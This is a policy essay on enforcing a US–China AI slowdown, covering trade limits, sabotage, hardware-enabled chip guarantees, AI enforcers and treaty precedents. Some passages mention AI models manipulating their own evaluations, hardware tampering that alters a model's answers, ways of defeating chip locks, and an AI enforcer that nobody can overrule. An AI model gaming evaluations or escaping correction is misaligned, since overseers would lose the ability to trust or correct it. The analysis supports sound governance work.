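In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Salib argue that China won't accept a deal to slow AI development if the deal keeps it in second place permanently. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten limits on trade, which they call "throttling", to get a mutual deal.

The United States has leverage over China. According to Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics* (December 2026), China can't make enough advanced chips to meet its own demand, and analysts there admit in private that its AI companies would suffer greatly without American chips. But China can retaliate, because it controls much of the supply of rare earths, metals needed for high-tech weapons and many other products. The American AI boom also relies on data centre components from China, according to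 Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* (September 2026).

The United States and China have already tried something like this. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* (November 2026) recounts that President Trump started a trade war in 2025 and backed down after China retaliated. His administration has since tightened the chip rules again, but in a way meant not to antagonise Beijing too much.

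Whether a threat of this kind works depends on which country can bear the cost for longer. Suppose a deal is worth 30 to each country, and each month of restricted trade costs the United States 2 and China 3. The United States would hold out for up to 15 months and China for up to 10, so if both knew these limits, China would settle at once. But each government has to guess the other's limit, and after 2025 Beijing probably thinks Washington's is quite low.

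A government can limit trade with a nuclear power without much risk of war, which is a clear advantage over using force. Trade limits are also fairly easy to reverse. After a false alarm, both countries would have lost some business and trust, but they could resume trading.

Trade restrictions are better suited to getting a country to negotiate than to stopping a breach in progress. A country that breaks the agreement can keep training AI on the chips it already has, and if it expects a decisive lead within months, it won't worry much about losing trade in the meantime.

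Chinese state media object to the whole approach. Global Times' *Targeting China's AI* (September 2026) attacked Amodei's plan to deny China advanced chips and then negotiate with it as a Cold War playbook. It argued that nobody can exclude China from AI now and that trying to would raise the risk of losing control. Goldstein and Salib do aim for a deal that doesn't leave China permanently behind. But a government pressured into negotiating may sign a deal it hardly values, and inspectors would then need the 95% detection rate in the last row of the earlier table.

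### Paying the follower to hold back

The leader could instead give the follower monthly access to technology for as long as the follower holds back its own frontier programme. Suppose each month of access is worth 3 to the follower and leaves the leader worse off by 1, and the follower gets 0 without a deal. If δ is 0.9 per month, the access is worth 30 to the follower in total. Racing in secret for a month would bring the follower another 5, but if the leader notices, it ends the access for good.

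The follower then complies as long as the leader has at least a 19% chance of noticing a breach. If the leader also has a 10% chance each month of ending the deal by mistake, the required chance of noticing rises to about 45%, which is still far from perfect monitoring. The leader saves money by ending the access, so punishing the follower requires no sacrifice, and the threat is as believable against a nuclear power as against anyone else. A false alarm interrupts a valuable deal but doesn't damage anything.

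The follower would be unwise to scrap its own programme in return, because the leader could then stop paying and still benefit from the follower's restraint. The follower needs to keep enough chips and engineers to resume the race, because that ability keeps the leader paying.

Chinese developers already learn from American models' outputs, published research and proven techniques without promising anything in return. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the American companies so closely. If American companies could withhold this help, they would have something to bargain with, but much of it leaks out whatever they do.

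For the same reason, ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down on its own and lose less of its lead than many people expect. If American companies delayed releasing new models by an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from. The institute's draft treaty gives a less hopeful estimate, that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause. That estimate is for a full stop, while ChinaTalk considers slower progress and delayed releases. However, Washington will offer less for a deal the more it believes it can manage alone.

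The leader can switch off access to models that run in its own data centres, so sharing that access is safer than sharing chips or knowledge of how to train a better model. Extra chips would bring the follower closer to a breakout, and the leader can't take the knowledge back.

Such a deal also fails if the gain from cheating is large enough. If a month of secret racing were worth 30 instead of 5, the follower would cheat even if the leader were certain to catch it.

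### Agreeing when to brake

Shlomit Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that the two countries skip the argument about how fast AI should move and agree in advance on warning signs and on what each will do when one appears. The signs might include a sharp rise in how much AI research AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their own evaluations, or an unusual jump in computing. When safeguards can't keep up, specified kinds of development would slow or pause before anyone reached the dangerous capability.

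She thinks the two governments have enough reason to start cooperating because both would lose if AI systems escaped human control. She doesn't expect them to trust each other or to agree on values such as privacy. She says perfect verification is impossible and aims instead to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the sensible choice.

Mistakes do unusually little harm under this plan. A false warning sign would only make both countries go slowly for a while when they didn't need to. In Gan's game, by contrast, a false alarm that sets off a race lowers each country's payoff by 1.5.

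It is hard to decide which country must stop when warning signs appear. The country in front will usually see them first. If it has to stop alone, the other catches up. If both have to stop, the follower gives up progress because of a system it hasn't built. Wagman's plan therefore moves the bargaining from how fast development may go to what should trigger a stop. The triggers may be easier to agree on, but they still favour one side or the other.

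The institute's draft includes a more basic objection to any plan for pausing later, which is that nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will become dangerous, so the pause might come too late. Wagman's reply is to act on early signs rather than wait for the capability itself, which helps only if the signs appear before the capability does.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (2026) doubts that China would make robust commitments on AI safety or keep them. Wagman's plan is meant to work without China's goodwill. But if a government ignored an agreed brake, its rival would still need a way to penalize it. Warning signs and brakes don't provide a penalty, so the plan has to rely on one from elsewhere, such as trade limits or a return to racing.

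### Sabotage and military strikes

The remaining option is to stop a breach by force. Under the institute's draft, a member with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence could disrupt the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy hardware. Except in emergencies, force would be a last resort after measures such as sanctions. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The institute spells out these rules because it thinks deterrence works better when everyone knows them.

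It cites four precedents: sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. China and the United States do, so a strike on a data centre in either country could lead to nuclear retaliation, and a promise not to retaliate would be one of the easiest parts of the treaty to break. The threat of a cyberattack is more believable than the threat of an air strike, because a cyberattack might disable the data centre without killing anyone.

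The payoffs in Gan's game give a sense of the danger. Suppose a war is worth 0 to both countries, and that sabotage which doesn't start a war brings them back to the pause, worth 2.5. A government that suspects a breach can sabotage the suspected project or wait. Waiting is worth 0.6 if the rival is guilty and 2.5 if it is innocent. Sabotage is then the better choice once the government is this sure of a breach:

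| Chance that sabotage starts a war | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13% |
| 30% | 39% |
| 60% | 79% |

A government needed to be 79% confident of a breach before restarting the race. If it thinks sabotage is fairly safe, it will want to attack on evidence it would consider far too weak to justify ending the agreement. The herders' alarm, which raised a suspicion of 5% to 21%, would be more than enough. About four in five attacks made on that evidence would hit a country that had done nothing wrong, and each would carry a 10% risk of war.

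Sabotage that only stops the breach is also a weak deterrent, for the reason Iklé gave. A cheat who gets caught returns to the pause having lost very little. With a 10% risk of war, inspectors would have to detect 74% of breaches to make cheating unattractive, compared with 32% when the response is to restart the race. If the attack also destroyed data centres worth 1 to the cheat, detecting 36% would be enough. Destructive sabotage therefore deters best, but it is also the most likely to start a war.

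The threat of a strike would affect countries that comply, too. An attacker could use the same list of declared sites that helps inspectors to choose targets. A government that fears a mistaken strike therefore has a reason to put some of its chips underground or leave them off the list, and its rival would have trouble telling those precautions from a breach.

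## Commitments that carry themselves out

A government that discovers a breach must still decide whether to respond, and restarting a race, cutting off trade or sabotaging a data centre may all look worse at that moment than doing nothing. The parties could instead agree on the response in advance and have a device carry it out automatically. Game theorists have designed several such devices, and some work even when the players meet only once and so have no future cooperation to lose.

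### A mediator for the herders

Suppose the two herders will share the meadow for a single season. Left to themselves, both overgraze and earn nothing. Now give them a mediator, a third party that acts for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that both herders have read. If both delegate, the mediator restrains for both. If only one delegates, it overgrazes on that herder's behalf. Either herder can still ignore it and choose alone. A's profits are:

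| | B delegates | B restrains alone | B defects alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| **A restrains alone** | −1 | 10 | −1 |
| **A defects alone** | 0 | 11 | 0 |

Delegating never earns A less than defecting, and it earns A 10 instead of 0 if B also delegates. B faces the same choice, so both delegating is a Nash equilibrium. Each then earns 10, and nobody has to detect a breach or give up earnings to punish one.

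With a mediator, the size of the temptation to defect also stops mattering. In the repeated game, if a herder could earn 200 by defecting alone, only very patient herders could deter it. Here that herder gets 0, because the mediator holds back on one herder's behalf only if the other has delegated too. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If A expects B to defect without delegating, A gets 0 with or without the mediator, so A has no reason to delegate.

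A contract with payments changes the profits instead. Suppose both herders sign a promise that whoever defects pays the other 2. Defecting against a herder who restrains then earns 9 instead of 11, and the victim gets 1 instead of −1. Restraint now earns each herder 1 more than defection, whatever the other does. Both have to sign, because players who can only promise payments without the other's acceptance don't reach cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

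Somebody also has to collect the money. If a lone defector earned 200, the payment would have to exceed 190, which is 19 seasons' profit from mutual restraint, and the herders would need to deposit it beforehand with someone they both trusted. Some gains can't be handed over at all, and lasting military dominance is probably one of them.

The players can do without a third party if each submits a program to play for them and the programs can read each other's code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called the stable outcomes of such games "program equilibria". The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both herders submit it, each earns 10, and a herder who switches to a program that overgrazes gets 0. This program is brittle, though, because one extra space in either copy makes both defect.

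A sturdier program restrains outright 5% of the time. Otherwise it runs the other herder's program against itself and copies what that program does. When two of these programs meet, they call each other back and forth, about 20 times on average, until one restrains outright and every earlier call copies it. A program that always defects against this one meets restraint only 5% of the time, so it earns 0.55 on average. Another type of program searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will restrain, and Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two of these will cooperate.

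All this depends on each player knowing that the code it has read is the code the other will run. Governments don't make decisions by running a published program, so they could use the idea only for conduct they had already automated.

### One theorem and an experiment

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem about mediators, contracts, repeated play and reputation. It applies to any one-round game in which some outcome is better for every player than a Nash equilibrium. Adding a mediator or a contract to such a game makes the better outcome's payoffs possible in a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing plans at any point, even after someone has deviated. Repeated play does the same if another round is likely enough. So does reputation, if players can also see the records of their partner's past partners, and those partners' partners.

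The proof uses the harsh rule from the repeated meadow. The bad equilibrium is the punishment for straying from the agreed plan, which includes proposing and approving the right contract. The theorem guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but the players might never reach it, because everyone rejecting every contract and defecting is also an equilibrium.

In a 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Emanuel Tewolde, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, described an experiment with six language models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini (Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*). The models were told to maximise their own points. Every combination of models played a prisoner's dilemma and three other games where selfish play leaves everyone worse off, making more than 50,000 decisions in total. When a mediator or contract was available, each model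 first proposed a design, and the players then voted on which to use.

In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which successful models became more common and unsuccessful ones rarer.

| What the researchers added to the game | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
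| Nothing | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| New partners, with each partner's record | 0.321 | not calculated |
| The same, plus the records of earlier partners | 0.227 | not calculated |
| A mediator | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| A contract | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Under the theorem, these mechanisms are about equally capable, but the models did not use them equally well. Tewolde suggests that this is because a contract states the changed incentives openly, while a player has to interpret a record of past behaviour. Giving the models more history made them cooperate less. The two weakest models often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest. GPT-4o sometimes worked out which action was best and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

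A contract can produce cooperation and still leave one side with most of the benefit. This imbalance does not show in the average score for contracts. One version of Gemini scored 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.557. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts.

These experiments tested language-model agents, not states. The agents cared only about points because the researchers told them to, and a government that does badly isn't replaced by copies of a more successful one. More importantly, the experimental software made every payment and carried out every mediator's plan without fail. The results show that agents can often find and accept a good agreement when a perfect enforcer guarantees it, but rival states would have to build the means of enforcement themselves.

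### Chips that refuse forbidden work

The experimenters could hold the players to their choices because the players could not act outside the software. AI developers depend on chips in a similar way. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, an August 2024 memo, proposed building compliance into the chips, and Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) developed the design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*.

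The design adds two parts to an AI chip. A guarantee processor checks the chip's work against the installed rules and can send outsiders signed statements about that work. A secure enclosure protects the chip and the processor from tampering and disables the device if someone tries to break in. One rule might stop the chip from training any model with more than a certain amount of compute unless the model had passed agreed safety tests. The device would accept new rules only if enough of the parties had signed them cryptographically.

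*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares two kinds of agreement that could use this hardware. Under a verification-based agreement, the chips only report what they are doing, and each country remains free to stop complying. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie think the verification-based agreement, though it sounds much weaker, would probably be more stable, because the first country to break it would gain less of a head start.

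Their model sets the value of continued cooperation at 1 for each country. Winning an open race is worth W, and there is a probability d that the race ends in catastrophe. If it doesn't, the first country to defect wins with probability h. Losing and catastrophe both count as zero. Neither country gains by defecting as long as

W × (1 − d) × h < 1.

Aarne and Petrie's main example puts W at 1.5 and d at 10%. The risk figure is loosely based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Cooperation then holds if the first defector has less than a 74% chance of winning. Other values give very different limits:

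| Value of winning, W | Risk of catastrophe, d | The first defector's chance of winning, h, must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 4 | 10% | 28% |
| 4 | 33% | 37% |

Between equal rivals, instant detection lowers h to about 50%, because both then start racing at the same time. Better monitoring can't lower it further, so neither kind of agreement is stable in the last two rows. A country that values winning at four times the present balance would defect even without a head start.

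Aarne and Petrie also state that cooperation is stable, whatever the head start, once d exceeds 1/W, but their own inequality gives 1 − 1/W. When W is 4, the risk of catastrophe therefore has to exceed 75%, not 25%. They acknowledge another weakness, that a country would probably rather lose to a rival than be destroyed. If losing is worth 0.3, the 74% in the first row falls to 68%.

Under a verification-based agreement, a country that discovers a breach can immediately use its own chips without restriction, which keeps h near 50%. Under a ruleset, a cheating country may have spent years secretly learning to unlock its chips, while the other country's chips still obey the rules. Locked chips could delay the other country's response, and in Gan's model of a pause, a two-month delay in restarting made cooperation unsustainable eight months sooner.

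No country can abandon a ruleset overnight, and if one starts making unrestricted chips, the others have time to react. Under a verification-based agreement, both sides keep a great deal of computing power that they could turn to dangerous work within hours if the agreement collapsed. Aarne and Petrie expect a ruleset to be more stable if a few hours of unrestricted work could win the race, though they don't find that scenario very plausible at present.

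### If someone breaks the lock

A cheat could corrupt the devices in the factory, divert them to a secret site or tamper with them in a known data centre. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If a batch contained 1,000 compromised devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. With 100 compromised devices the chance would be about 10%, and with only one it would be 0.1%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against a large secret training run, which takes thousands of chips, but it is almost useless against the theft of a trained model, which may take only one compromised device.

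A software flaw would be worse, because a country that found one might unlock huge numbers of chips without touching them. Countries also fear flaws planted on purpose. Observers have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two American encryption standards, and a back door in a physical enclosure might be even harder to spot.

Rival blocs could guard against this by each supplying their own guarantee processor for the device, which would lock down unless the processors' outputs matched. A secret flaw in one processor would then not be enough to let anyone cheat. But anyone who could make the outputs differ could shut the device down, so the arrangement protects against secret cheating better than against sabotage.

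The parties also have to decide who can change the rules. If the device requires a signature from only one of the two signatories, the United States or China could rewrite the rules alone. If it requires both signatures, either country could block any change, including one that would fix a flaw only that country knew how to exploit.

Rules that expire unless the parties renew them give a cheat even more power. After freeing its own chips, it could refuse to renew and leave its rival's chips locked. Letting either country extend the old rules on its own would remove that threat. But after agreeing to stricter rules, a country could secretly extend the laxer ones on chips it claimed to have lost. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips whose rules have expired could fall back on permanent baseline rules that allow small jobs and models already known to be safe. A country could then keep its hospitals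 and businesses running during a dispute. However, the baseline would be very hard to build into early versions.

A chip also cannot detect every breach. It can measure how much computing a job uses, but whether the result is harmful may depend on what people later do with it.

### What companies have built so far

In a February 2025 talk, David Dalrymple, who worked on the 2025 design, divided the question of feasibility into six smaller problems and said they were "not all completely solved" (Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*). By late 2026, companies had built or announced some related parts for narrower purposes.

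The most widely used commitment of this kind only checks chips. Nvidia is requiring cloud providers outside the United States to install Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies chips' identity and location, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, while the world has about 20 million frontier AI chips. It can help reveal a smuggled chip, but it doesn't stop anyone from using a chip to train a forbidden model.

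A standard from the company OPAQUE comes closer to a rule that enforces itself. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) explains that a model's weights stay encrypted until the computer proves that it meets conditions set by the model's developer. A separate service checks the proof and releases the decryption key only if the proof satisfies every condition. OPAQUE has run this on real hardware, including an Nvidia H100. However, the public test suite uses synthetic evidence, so passing it shows that the logic works, not that a particular machine is secure. The system also can't distinguish a genuine signature from one made with a key that an attacker has extracted from the hardware.

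Physical protection is less advanced. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes devices with a layer of sensors bonded to the back. The chip won't start if someone removes it. AMD intends the devices for defence systems, networking equipment and similar uses, not for training large models. Samples are due in the second half of 2027, and AMD cautions that tamper-resistant doesn't mean tamper-proof. An agreement that began next year would therefore have to rely mainly on inspections and reports.

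### An AI system as the enforcer

An AI system could apply rules that are too vague for a chip to enforce. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes a "self-executing commitment mechanism" in which AI agents carry out a government's instructions except where an action would violate a chosen treaty. A rival could check how the government had configured its agents, so it would need less access to their daily use. But the government could still give forbidden work to people, or to a second set of agents that don't follow the treaty.

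In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI could uphold an agreement for millions of years, and possibly trillions. Human institutions change because their members die, change their minds and lose track of what the founders meant. A digital institution could store its goals in many copies, repair corrupted ones, and have its AI systems check one another for drift from those goals. If most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself, rivals would have little chance of overthrowing it.

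Such an institution would come closer to a perfect enforcer than anything else in the literature. It could watch constantly, apply the same standard to everyone and punish a superpower. It would still depend on sensors and reports, so it could miss breaches or accuse the innocent. The powers would also first have to agree to create something stronger than themselves. That would probably take more cooperation than the AI limits it was meant to enforce.

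They would also have to trust it. Good behaviour in tests doesn't prove that a system will behave well once nobody can overrule it. The security firm Eclypsium has shown that attackers can change a model's answers by tampering with the hardware it runs on, according to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. A model can also cause a dangerous false alarm without any tampering. In spring 2026, the US military almost boarded a ship because an AI-assisted intelligence report falsely described it as a Chinese ship carrying nuclear components.

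The longer the instructions were meant to last, the harder it would be to agree on them. When the herders argued over who should get 11 a season and who 9, a herder with a discount factor of 0.99 would hold out for up to 19 seasons, and one with a discount factor of 0.999 for up to 200. Governments settling terms for the next million years would likewise have strong reasons to hold out. Negotiators often get past such arguments with vague wording that each side reads its own way, but an AI enforcer would have to act on one reading. *Treaty-Following AI* discusses choosing a reading through the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation or a special tribunal, but a tribunal would again require an outside judge whom both powers accept.

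Mistakes in the instructions are the most serious problem. If there is a 1% chance each year that events show the rules to be badly wrong, there is a 63% chance of it happening within a century. An enforcer that nobody can alter would keep applying the faulty rules. But if a few officials can alter it, a government could try to bribe, threaten or replace them.

A fixed end date would limit the damage. Cooperation based on retaliation breaks down if the herders know which season is the last, but a mediator doesn't rely on the threat of future retaliation. It could enforce restraint for five years, including the fifth, and then shut down unless both parties renewed it. Each party would still have to watch for the other secretly preparing to race on the day it ended.

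### Who can alter the device

With each of these devices, a party has less need to trust what its rival will do, but it has to trust the device and whoever built it, runs it or can change it. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about whether its location checks could give the United States a back door into secure systems, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia denied it, but an American company's denial can't settle the matter for Beijing.

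Trusting a device can be easier than trusting a government, because both sides can take sample devices apart before they rely on them. But a party that wants to cheat will then be tempted to defeat the device. Suppose both herders delegate to the mediator, and B tries to trick it into restraining on A's behalf while B overgrazes. If the trick fails, the mediator overgrazes on A's behalf too, and both earn nothing. When a lone defector earns 11, the attempt is worthwhile for B only if its chance of success is above 91%. When a lone defector earns 200, any chance above 5% is enough.

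## How weakly enforced agreements have fared

Governments have concluded more than 250,000 treaties, and hardly any had a tamper-proof device or an enforcer stronger than the members. Most have relied on the members' own reports, whatever outsiders happened to notice, and the members' wish to keep the agreement going. The AI pledges and accords of the past three years have even less to support them.

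### Ozone, anthrax and missiles

Under the Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to stop making CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas once common in insulating foam, by 2010. Each country reports its own production, and the reported total was soon close to zero. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues announced that routine measurements of the atmosphere didn't match these reports. Emissions since 2012 had been about 13,000 tonnes a year higher than before, a rise of roughly 25%.

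Global readings showed that someone was making CFC-11, but not who. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) then used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40–60% of the rise in emissions to eastern China. There were too few stations elsewhere to locate the source of the rest. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11. China's government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level without any country having imposed a sanction.

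The CFC-11 violations were easier to stop because they came from factories saving money on foam. Beijing had the power to shut the factories down and little to lose by doing so. Scientists could also look for CFC-11 without anyone's permission because it escapes and spreads around the world, whereas a secret AI training run leaves no such trace.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three sponsors but secretly ran a germ-weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government raised a possible breach of the treaty in 1980, but some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. A formal complaint would have gone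 to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992, President Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

This gives reason to doubt that large secret projects will leak. If each of 30,000 workers had a one in a thousand chance of exposing the programme in a given year, the rate used in the earlier whistleblower illustration, Western governments would have received about 420 reports between 1975 and Pasechnik's defection. They received only fragments of information. Most employees knew only their own part of the work, and the Soviet Union didn't let them leave the country.

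Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 846 were American and 1,846 Soviet. The treaty's inspections were among the most intrusive that two rivals have ever accepted. Inspectors watched the destruction, made short-notice visits, and kept a permanent post outside one missile plant in each country.

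The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. American officials later concluded that Russia had begun testing a forbidden cruise missile by about 2008, and they accused it publicly in 2014. Russia denied this and made accusations of its own. The two countries could discuss the dispute in a joint commission, but nobody could settle it for them. The United States left the treaty in 2019, both because it believed Russia was cheating and because the treaty did not limit China's missiles. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, had told Congress in 2017 that about 95% of China's missile force would have violated the treaty if China had been a member.

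The suspected breach began years after inspections had ended, so the treaty's collapse is weak evidence that inspections don't work. It more strongly suggests that inspections need to last as long as the limits they protect, and that a treaty between two leading powers can fail because of a third country.

| Treaty | Who was watching | Time until the breach became public |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Independent atmospheric scientists | About 6 years |
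| Biological Weapons Convention | National intelligence agencies | 5 years to an accusation, 17 to an admission |
| INF Treaty | National intelligence agencies, after inspections ended | About 6 years from the first suspected tests |

In the main example of Gan's model of a pause, the honest country has at most 12 months to detect a secret advance. All three of these breaches lasted years longer than that. The world could tolerate the delay because none of them could give the violator an outright win. Extra CFC-11 slowed the recovery of the ozone layer, and neither germ weapons nor a new cruise missile could cancel out a rival's nuclear arsenal.

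### Whether treaties need sanctions

Lawyers and political scientists have disagreed for decades about why states keep their agreements. *On Compliance* (1993), by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argues that states mostly obey treaties without any threat of punishment. It gives three reasons: governments negotiate treaties to suit their own interests, following a standing rule saves them from recalculating the costs and benefits every time, and officials generally feel bound by what their country has signed. When states do violate treaties, the paper argues, the cause is usually vague wording, too little money or administrative control, or the time it takes to change an economy.

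Chayes and Chayes argued that sanctions are mostly a waste of effort, because states seldom agree to them or use them, and those that are used tend to be costly and look illegitimate. They preferred what they called management, which means making conduct visible, settling disputes about what the rules mean, and helping members that can't comply. The CFC-11 case fits their account well, but the Soviet biological weapons programme doesn't, because the Soviet government knew what the rule meant and could have obeyed it.

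George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance was high but thought it proved little. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. If the members of a fishing treaty promise to catch no more than they already catch, they can comply perfectly without protecting any more fish. A deeper treaty offers bigger gains from cooperation, but also bigger gains from cheating while others comply, so it needs larger penalties. Downs and his co-authors suspected that most treaties were shallow because governments knew they couldn't enforce deeper ones. Barrett uses the same reasoning in his work on environmental treaties when he warns about good compliance records.

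The INF Treaty was a deep agreement because it abolished a whole class of missiles, and both sides kept it for about twenty years without a court or formal sanctions. Chayes and Chayes could count that as a success. But each side could respond to a breach by building and deploying its missiles again, which the other badly wanted to avoid. Breaking the treaty therefore carried a penalty, even though the text didn't specify one.

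In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) collected 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties, converted the results to a common scale, and pooled the 82 better studies. Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall.

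*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, showed promise for improving treaties' results. Complaint, oversight and transparency mechanisms made no detectable difference. The condition for deterrence, (y − x)F > g, roughly predicts this, because better detection adds almost no deterrence when the penalty F is close to zero.

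For AI, though, the review is weaker evidence than its title suggests. It covers only treaties with more than two members, which excludes the INF Treaty and would exclude a deal between Washington and Beijing. It also compares treaties that governments chose to design differently. States may accept sanctions mainly where they already intend to comply, in which case their compliance wouldn't show that sanctions work. And failing to find an effect doesn't prove there was none, particularly for security treaties, where the important outcome is often a war that didn't happen.

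One result even favours Chayes and Chayes. Studies that measured a treaty's impact from signing found larger effects than studies that started at ratification or when the treaty came into force. Sanctions can't explain the difference, because they don't apply at signing. Hoffman and his co-authors attribute it to socialization, meaning that negotiating and signing change what governments regard as normal. They also found signs that larger negotiating forums produce weaker results, which is encouraging for talks between two countries.

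Signing a treaty can also do harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results in the review and was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they ignore them.

The choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of penalty. Ronald Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* (1994) compares two ways of stopping oil tankers from polluting the sea. For years, treaties limited how much oil a ship could discharge, and crews widely ignored the limits because nobody could watch them in mid-ocean. Later rules required ships to carry equipment that made discharges unnecessary. The equipment was expensive, but nearly all tankers installed it. Inspectors could see it in port, insurers and the societies that certify ships wouldn't deal with owners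 who lacked it, and port states could detain ships without it. The governments and the oil trade were the same in both periods, but under the later rules a breach was easy to see and somebody nearby had the power to act on it.

### The first AI pledges

AI companies and governments have produced several arrangements since 2023. For each one, the table gives whoever does an enforcer's main jobs.

| Arrangement | Who observes | Who judges | Who can punish |
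|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Outside researchers, from what companies publish | Nobody officially | Nobody under the commitments |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Company staff and an outside auditor | A committee of the company's own board | Nobody under the Accord |
| Offers to slow down if rivals do | Nobody yet | Each company for itself | Rivals, by resuming |
| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic | Anthropic | Investors and regulators, if Anthropic misled the market |
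| OpenAI's proposed capability limits | Undecided; each developer now measures its own models | Undecided | Undecided |
| US–China incident channel (planned) | Each government, at home | Each government | Nobody |
| US–China understanding on military AI | Each side's intelligence agencies | Each government for itself | The other side, by dropping its own restraint |

Only the 2023 commitments are old enough to have been scored. The Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to sign that year, and Apple followed in 2024. They made eight promises, on matters such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft and labelling AI-made images.

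In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the team settled the rest by discussion. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, then Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest at 13%.

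Compliance varied across promises much as Downs and his co-authors would expect. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps to advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public safety information with the government. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, with 11 companies at zero, and only Anthropic described a programme for catching insiders who might steal the weights. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores it lists.) The highest average, 92%, was for watermarking and tracing AI-made media, and many companies earned their scores because they made no audio or image models.

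The scores measure only what companies disclosed about their conduct. A company that protected its model weights well but published nothing about it would score zero, even though, with one exception, the companies never promised to publish such information. The study therefore can't establish whether they kept 53% of their promises, or far fewer or more. Wang and colleagues think the main design flaw is that the White House took public promises without creating a way to check them. They add that a public promise can give the impression that a company is acting when it has changed nothing. The scores also can't show what companies would have done without the commitments, which Downs and his colleagues would want to know.

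### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is one page long. According to Hindustan Times, it calls for four layers of control at every company that develops or deploys frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
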